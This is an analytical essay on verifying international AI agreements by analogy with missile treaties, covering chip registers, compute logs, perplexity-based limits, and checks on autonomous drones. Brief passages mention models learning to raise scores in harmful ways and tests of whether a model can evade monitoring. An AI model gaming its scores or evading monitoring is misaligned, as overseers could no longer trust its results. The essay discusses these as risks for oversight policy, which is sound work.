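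The 1,000 missing chips could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in 12 days, so a gap of this size matters. The table shows smaller gaps in the same stock of 100,000 chips.

| Missing chips | Time they need to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 4 months | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3 years | 3% | About 26,000 |

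Inspectors would probably miss ten chips, but that few can't do much under this cap. The hundred in the middle row are the problem, and inspectors would need ten times as many checks to find them reliably. The problem gets worse as countries buy more chips. If the declared stock grew to a million, 1,000 missing chips would be 0.1 percent of it, and 300 checks would again have a 26 percent chance of exposing the gap.

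Baker adds a rule that sites must hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on, so that a warehouse can't claim it has just shipped whichever chip the inspectors ask for. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had moved a serial number onto a different chip.

Several computers at known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. The chip would sign the reply with a secret key to identify itself. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips. Another device at the declared address could then answer while the real chip worked somewhere else.

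Random checks of a register cannot find chips that nobody entered in it. Finding them would depend on satellites, intelligence and factory counts, as finding undeclared missiles did. Baker would add challenge inspections at suspect sites, which the missile treaties lacked.

### What the chips are computing

A country can break a cap on AI computing with declared chips that never leave their racks, whereas a declared SS-25 missile in its garage complied with START I. Our imaginary country could break the cap in under three hours, between two inspections, by using all its declared chips. Someone therefore has to monitor continuously what the chips are doing.

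The nearest missile method is the exchange of telemetry under START I, in which each party compared the tapes it received with its own recordings. For AI, data centres would log what their chips did, and inspectors would check the logs by having part of the work repeated on hardware that both sides trust and comparing the results.

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes one chip about 280,000 hours, while 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. An operator with that many chips could therefore break the cap in 12 days by mislabelling 1 percent of the work. If inspectors repeated 300 randomly chosen pieces of the log, each covering the same amount of chip time, they would again have about a 95 percent chance of finding a false entry. The log would also have to account for all the chip time, because repeating logged work cannot expose work the operator left out. Power meters could help, since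 a supposedly idle chip should not be drawing full power.

MIRI's *Summary* also describes ways to recognise training from the outside. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange a lot of data, so inspectors could watch the traffic between them, or the treaty could limit the capacity of their connections. But operators could try to disguise the traffic. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, can also be hard to recognise, because generating the attempts involves the same kind of computation as answering customers.

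Repeating the work requires the model and the data, which are probably the most valuable secrets in the data centre. Information barriers addressed the same problem for warheads. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that combines single-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where computers can check sensitive work without revealing it. Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic idea that inspired the neutron test for warheads, could in principle show that a computation followed the rules while hiding the model. As in the Trilateral Initiative, each side would have to trust the equipment.

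### How ready the methods are

Traditional inspections could start soonest. MIRI thinks inspectors could count chips and install cameras in data centres almost immediately, perhaps under an arrangement like START. Methods for checking computations are still being piloted. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that Amodo is building a system for repeating work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in making the field sound promising, but tests by experts trying to defeat the monitoring can provide good evidence of whether it works.

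The last column of the table matters because OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

| Missile method | Counterpart for chips | Readiness in December 2026 | Does it rely on cryptography? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTM | Satellite images, power and heat data | Usable for large sites, weak for small ones | No |
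| Declarations | Register of chips | Could start now, with gaps for old chips | No |
| Portal monitoring | Gate checks and production counts at chip factories | Proven for missiles; chips are far smaller | No |
| Unique identifiers | Serial numbers that inspectors read in person | Could start now | No |
| Unique identifiers | Chips that report their own location | Needs better protection against tampering | Yes |
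| Telemetry | Activity logs and repeated samples | Small pilots | Partly, to protect the logs |
| Information barriers | Sealed computing and proofs that hide the model | Early versions, not yet secure against a state | Yes |

According to DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any particular chip is at risk.

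The main danger for a treaty is forged digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. A state that could forge one could fake a chip's location or rewrite an old log. Software is fairly easy to update, but manufacturers often build a chip's basic keys into the hardware, where a flaw may last as long as the chip. An agreement that relied on signatures should therefore use the new standards from the start and let a commission replace them without a new treaty. It should also keep the inspectors, who can read a serial number even if signatures can be forged.

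### Baker's qualified optimism, and what others have added

Baker bases his "qualified optimism" about AI verification on a comparison with nuclear agreements. Of the obstacles that nuclear negotiators faced, he identifies three that would most hinder a compute agreement: secrecy, cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. He argues that preparation could reduce each one to a level that some nuclear agreement overcame. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, so states could presumably accept having to disclose their data centres.

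To estimate the cost of inspecting data centres, Baker compares them with the civilian nuclear sites that the IAEA inspects. The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year, while estimates put the number of large data centres worldwide at between 100 and 1,000. Even with 1,000 data centres, the same number of inspections would allow almost three visits to each per year. Baker concludes that inspections would cost less than the IAEA's or "roughly" the same, but his "roughly" includes anything less than ten times the IAEA's cost. He wrote in 2023, before much of the recent boom in data centre construction.

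His optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system early, with flexible powers, so that they can extend it when there is political will. Neither condition has been met. The pilots are a start on the first, but no two rival states have even a small inspection system for AI chips.

The comparison is useful, but it treats the obstacles separately. The IAEA learned to inspect commercial plants, and the missile treaties gave inspectors access to military bases. A compute cap would raise commercial and military concerns in the same building, where a company might serve both commercial customers and an intelligence agency. Baker, who did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, also concedes that states may accept a smaller burden for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.

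Harack and colleagues want their conclusions to hold even if things go badly, so they assume that training will spread to small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that spies and soldiers will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about rules on AI weapons. Because every tool has weaknesses, they would combine satellites and intelligence, checks on staff, monitoring of chips and electricity, and secure enclosures around the hardware, so that a cheat would have to evade all of them at once.

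American and Chinese researchers have begun to write about AI verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, discusses three approaches that could complement one another: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and audits fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitoring equipment in chips and data centres under infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, including with industry and the authorities.

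Official talks are less advanced. Beijing presented an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, but Washington had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

Better algorithms are the most serious difficulty for a compute cap. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that takes 32 times the cap today would fit under it in five years. MIRVs had a similar effect on SALT I, because they let the same number of silos hold more warheads.

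The parties could lower the cap to match. After five years it would be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the ten missing chips that looked harmless in the earlier table could reach it in about five weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban answers the objection in principle, but the parties would have to enforce it with interviews and whistleblowers, and researchers are much harder to count than chips. Scher and colleagues admit that progress in AI methods could make their agreement less effective. A compute cap looks like a way to gain some years, and how many depends on how fast algorithms improve.

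Trained models are also easy to copy. A country that scrapped an SS-20 had one missile fewer, but deleting a model achieves nothing if someone has kept a copy of the weights. A cap on training would leave every existing model in place, including those that anyone can download, though it could still slow the arrival of more capable ones. Running a model for many users also takes a lot of chips. MIRI thinks states might be able to monitor every running copy of a model if its developer kept the weights secure in a few data centres.

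Private companies own most of the sites, but this has a precedent. Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside the privately owned Hercules plant in Utah. When other countries worried that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear powers offered to accept inspections at their own commercial plants, and Baker reports that this did much to ease this worry. Washington and Beijing could make a similar offer to other countries with large data centres.

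Cloud computing is harder to deal with because a company can rent chips on another continent. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. The register would need to show who was using each chip as well as where it was.

Inspectors might also steal secrets. Under New START, hosts covered the re-entry vehicles to prevent this, and a data centre's hosts could let inspectors read serial numbers while keeping them away from screens and network cables. But the potential loss is greater at a data centre, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model, while seeing a warhead's shape is not enough to build one. The early stages of an agreement should therefore probably rely on counting chips and measuring power, which reveal little about the models.

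*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, argues that nobody can distinguish a research programme that complies with a treaty from one that does not. In 1922 the naval powers could limit battleships by tonnage, but R Street sees no equivalent for AI. Dodge and Hochberg make the related point that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a fraudulent email campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory".

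They are right that counting chips could not enforce rules on how people use AI. But a compute cap applies regardless of what a model is for, so inspectors would need to know only how large a training run was. The cap is an attempt to give AI agreements a measurable quantity to limit, like tonnage, which they have lacked. It is still uncertain whether inspectors could determine the size of a run if the operator tried to deceive them, because the pilots are only beginning to test this.

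Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat, and say that compute is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and chip-making tools instead. But the United States would then have to track many of the same chips without any Chinese cooperation, and Dodge and Hochberg complain that current export controls leak. If governments can't trace chips well enough for a treaty, it is hard to see how they could do it well enough for an embargo. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about motives is better. If China believes it is behind, it has good reason to want a cap that slows the leader and to evade that cap at home.

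### Compute or perplexity?

Many people who build AI now want governments to prepare for limits. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodo dates the request to 28 July and says leading figures from all the major developers made it. In November and December, two of those companies publicly disagreed about what a limit should measure.

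On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If a model gives the words or word fragments that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

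perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

For example, a model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 at the point where models began consistently solving long-standing mathematical problems.

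On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on the idea. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and that these limits could rise as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They would use perplexity alongside other tests. They also said that OpenAI lost ground to competitors because it paused training in September, which is the usual reason for wanting rivals to accept the same rule.

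Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses too much. Perplexity measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, which can make the model far more capable while hardly changing its perplexity. The table gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, taken from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic's capability index combines the results of many tests.

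| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only the first stage might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to raise their scores in harmful ways. He would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He suggested that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

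His figures are also evidence against a cap on compute alone. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

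The METR employee is probably right about companies that are willing to share results. Two rival states, however, would have to weigh precision against ease of checking. Chips are a cruder measure than perplexity but easier to check, as silos were compared with throw-weight in SALT II. To verify a perplexity limit, inspectors would have to test the model on text its developers had never seen and make sure that nobody had substituted a weaker model. MIRI suggests running such tests in sealed computing environments that confirm the weights are those the developer trained or deployed, but warns that today's chips may not keep those environments secure against a state.

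## Applying the missile methods to rules on military AI

A cap on compute would not stop a country from building drones that choose their own targets, because a model that recognises tanks can run on a chip inside the drone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concedes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Governments have mainly discussed two other kinds of rule. One is a ban or limit on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The other is a promise to keep humans in control of major military decisions, especially the use of nuclear weapons.

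### A software switch and an unseen decision

New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but an armed drone looks the same whether a pilot or its own computer decides when to fire. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that if a drone can already find and track targets and waits only for a human's "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

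Letting inspectors read the software would not solve the problem. Altmann (2024), in *Checking Compliance With an Autonomous Weapon Ban*, expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing, the owner could upload a different version afterwards. Breakout could therefore be much faster than with missiles, because an army might update a thousand drones in a day, while refilling empty missile silos takes years.

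It is also unclear what the human has to do. Under American policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a human operator "selects" the target. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether the operator must move a cursor onto the target or can just say "Go" when the computer presents only one target.

A promise about major decisions is even harder to check, because there is no weapon to inspect. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) says that a rival probably could not tell whether a country was following limits on AI in nuclear command and control.

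A person can also take part in a decision but have little influence over it. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran in February 2026, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. One officer approving them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. One missile that day destroyed a school in Minab, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues, citing a Military Times investigation, say the likely cause was an AI targeting system whose old data still listed the school as a military site. Humans were involved in that strike, so it would apparently have satisfied a rule that required only human involvement.

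### Missile methods in an invented drone treaty

Suppose two rivals agree to keep no more than 500 autonomous attack drones each. The agreement doesn't limit remotely controlled drones, and each side has about 10,000 of them. Each worries that the other will secretly convert some of these to autonomous control. The table lists five methods adapted from the missile treaties.

| Method | Missile treaties | Drone treaty | What the other side would learn |
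|---|---|---|---|
| Count what is visible | Silos and submarine tubes | Cap all armed drones, whatever their software | Numbers and bases |
| Count by type | Every missile of a type tested with MIRVs | Every drone of a type that has attacked without a human in a test | How well the drones perform |
| Require visible differences | New silos for MIRVed missiles | Remotely controlled drones must lack certain hardware | The drone's electronics |
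| Hold exhibitions | New missiles and bombers | New drones and their firing controls | How commands reach the weapon, which could help a rival jam them |
| Check records later | Telemetry tapes | Sealed logs of attacks | Sensors and tactics, after a delay |

Counting every armed drone is the simplest method, because changing a drone's software would not change the count. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones for this reason, much as the INF Treaty banned missiles whether or not they were nuclear-armed.

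But armies would then have to give up drones that the treaty was never meant to stop. Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles but thinks it is too late, since about 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft by 2024. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. Thousands of small ones fit in a warehouse, and soldiers can turn a hobby drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade. A count would work better for large uncrewed aircraft and ships, which need runways or ports.

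Counting by type worked for MIRVs because radars could detect a missile releasing several objects. But a drone hitting a truck on a test range looks the same whether a person or software chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann expect a powerful autonomous force to need large tests, which would be hard to hide. That is plausible for a swarm of hundreds of drones, but much less so for drones that attack alone.

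A country could also test software on one type of drone and then easily install it on the rest. The treaty could count every type with similar sensors and computers as autonomous, but then most of the 10,000 permitted drones might count towards the limit of 500. Observers at an exercise could ask the hosts to jam the drones' radio link. If the drones still picked out targets and attacked, they would be autonomous, but a failure to attack wouldn't prove they weren't, because the hosts might have switched that mode off.

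A visible difference helps only if it affects what the drone can do, unlike the red box on Russia's RS-24, which was only a label. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes checking whether a weapon contains AI chips and which parts they control. Kallenborn thinks the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Its presence would prove little, because a remotely controlled drone may use the chip to process images or steer in its last seconds of flight.

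He may be too confident about the first point. He also writes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. So a missing chip would rule out only the more capable systems, and only until someone installed one.

At an exhibition, inspectors could limit themselves to what CSET calls "verification zones", the parts of a weapon that AI must not control, such as those that fire it. They could then record a hash of the approved software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. CSET suggests that inspectors could use the hash at the next visit to check that the software was still the same.

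Between visits, however, the owner could load another version and later restore the approved one. Monitoring devices on the drones could report every change, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that this might be dangerous. If an army improved its software just before a conflict, the alert could lead its rival to assume it was cheating. Storing the code in hardware nobody can rewrite would avoid this, though the army then couldn't fix faults without replacing parts.

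### Checking an attack after it has happened

Gubrud and Altmann concluded that nobody could verify the absence of an autonomous mode, so they proposed checking how armies had actually used their weapons. A human would have to order every attack by a remotely controlled drone, and the drone's owner would keep evidence of the order:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
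2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the command.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which also records when the drone fired.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the hashes and times, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the record of a particular attack and check that it still gives the same hash.

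The operator could have ordered the attack if they gave the command at 14:03:05 and the drone fired at 14:03:09, but not if the drone fired before the command. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks would send its data to the control station beforehand.

Suppose a country carries out 2,000 drone attacks in a war, 100 of them without a human order. Inspectors who ask for 60 records at random have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of the 100. This assumes that every attack left a hash. A secret force of drones without glass boxes would leave no hashes, so the inspectors would need other evidence that it existed.

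Kallenborn suggests how investigators could tell whether drones were autonomous. Drones that react faster than people can, or that attack in larger numbers than operators could control, are probably autonomous. Investigators can also examine wreckage, and finding that a drone had no means of receiving commands would be strong evidence of autonomy. But drones flying a pre-programmed route can look like a swarm, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

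Such evidence is hard to use, as a case from Libya shows. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. If the drone's users had kept a sealed log, it might have settled the question.

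The hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. An operator could approve every target the computer proposed without checking it, and the logs would still be genuine. Inspectors might notice that he never took more than two seconds to decide, so the treaty could set a minimum time or require him to confirm the target separately.

If the inspectors' database leaked, an enemy could learn from the times of the attacks how fast a country was using up its drones. Gubrud and Altmann say a leak would reveal only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. The full records would reveal more, so Altmann would let states withhold them for months, though probably not much longer than a year.

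With such a delay, sealed logs cannot provide warning of a breakout. They are better suited to verifying a rule that humans must order attacks than a cap of 500 autonomous drones. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. In 2024, eleven years after the first proposal, he still listed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating as work to be done.

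### Which limits Lamberth and Scharre think could work

Lamberth and Scharre studied earlier attempts to control weapons to find out what made them succeed. In their account, governments want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising compared with its military value. The limit is workable if it is clear, armed forces can keep to it, others can check it and few countries need to agree. In a longer version of the study, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), they call military value the most important influence on whether governments want a limit.

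Their examples show how a ban's wording can leave a loophole. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically allowed. A ban on weapons that attack "without human involvement" could fail in the same way if one person launched a thousand drones with a single command.

They think a ban on all military AI is out of reach but consider four ways of checking narrower limits. Software inspections will remain weak until somebody solves the problem that software can be updated after it is inspected. Limits on size, weight or payload are easier to check because these features are visible and hard to change. Governments could regulate behaviour that others can see, for example by agreeing on how armed autonomous ships should act near other vessels and how they should signal that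 they are about to use force. Governments could also restrict the chips needed to train advanced models, though this would do little about models that have already leaked.

Rules on how ships behave look the most promising. Both navies would be present at an encounter, neither would have to let the other inspect its software, and both would want to avoid an accidental battle. A software update could change a ship's behaviour, but the other navy would then see the result. The physical limits that Lamberth and Scharre suggest for small drones have become less realistic since they wrote, because few armies will give up a weapon that Russia and Ukraine use by the million.

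### Do nuclear precedents help?

Researchers disagree about how much the nuclear treaties can inform rules on AI. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) reports that critics see the comparison as a distraction from the new rules AI needs. He accepts that the two technologies differ in several ways. For example, governments tightly controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI.

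He still finds reciprocal risk reduction useful, in which one power takes a small voluntary step, tries to persuade its rivals to match it, and persists. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to start, because it cares less about military advantage in AI than the United States, China or Russia do. Relying on the EU is also a weakness, since a concession from it would do little to reassure the United States about China.

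Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, defend the nuclear comparison more strongly in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that nuclear treaties are the best-documented case of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify. But they also identify the main gap, which is that no test comparable to the INF Treaty's neutron measurements can show that an AI system will not escalate a crisis. Those measurements were physical, and experts on both sides could check the results.

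The Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no verification system, suggests that rules on military AI could be hard to verify. The same laboratory equipment can be used for medicine or weapons, many countries and companies have that equipment, and governments have never agreed on how to inspect laboratories. Military AI has the same problems, and software is harder to find than a laboratory.

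Fujimoto and Benz hope that compute is a better guide to risk in military systems than in general ones, which would give inspectors something to measure. They present this as a hypothesis to test. It may hold for large models that advise commanders, but it looks doubtful for a drone that needs only a small model.

### What governments have agreed so far

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A false alarm in September 1983 shows why this matters. Soviet satellites signaled five incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, departed from procedure and judged the warning false. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it.

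Like the Moscow Treaty, the 2024 statement has no checks of its own, but both countries have reason to keep it because neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake. The harder question is how much the human relies on the machine. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to war during the American operation against Iran because an AI system had produced a false intelligence report.

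Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI and to set up a separate channel for reporting serious incidents. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

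Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their declaration with Putin on nuclear war. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. China's official news agency said only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

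TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, the understanding would allow fully autonomous drones to fight the rest of the battle.

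United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended two days later. The convention has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. Seven parties, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, and in October 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the meeting by objecting to its agenda, while the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Antena 3 lists China among the states open to a new protocol, and Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

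Early on 21 November the delegates agreed to two more years of work. A group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called the mandate "watered-down".

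Wan and colleagues prefer to bypass the consensus rule, as a group of states did in 2007 to ban cluster munitions. Those states set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, and 111 countries signed the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make using them more embarrassing, but it would leave out the countries whose drones most need checking.

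### Starting with promises nobody can check

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, without limiting weapons. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent misunderstandings. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea. In 1987 they created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as another confidence-building measure, and the centers later carried START I's notifications.

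War on the Rocks recommends judging the US–Chinese dialogue and incident channel by this standard. Neither has verification or enforcement, but rivals can use a hotline without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is or letting each other inspect their software. Regular information sharing can also give early warning when one side stops. But either side can stop easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it ended its exchange of military information under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

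Critics object that unverified promises constrain only the countries that choose to keep them. Altmann argues that a country that secretly kept autonomous weapons could defeat one that gave them up, so even a country that meant to comply has a reason to cheat. GIGA, a German research institute, considers voluntary measures such as the US Political Declaration on military AI clearly insufficient without treaty obligations and verification.

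Some unverified rules have nevertheless lasted. Gubrud and Altmann say that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But armies lose little by giving up those weapons, whereas an army without autonomous drones might lose to one that has them. The objection is therefore strong against an unverified ban but much weaker against a channel for reporting incidents. A government that honestly reports a malfunction gives up some secrecy and suffers some embarrassment, but it keeps its weapons.

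States might still distrust what they are told over the channel. If an American drone sank a Chinese patrol boat and Washington reported a software failure, Beijing might suspect that someone had ordered the attack. Fujimoto and Benz warn that such accidents would be very hard to explain, because AI systems can fail in unpredictable ways. Sealed logs could help, since they might show that no operator had sent a command. Altmann suggests that states could start keeping these logs voluntarily before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.
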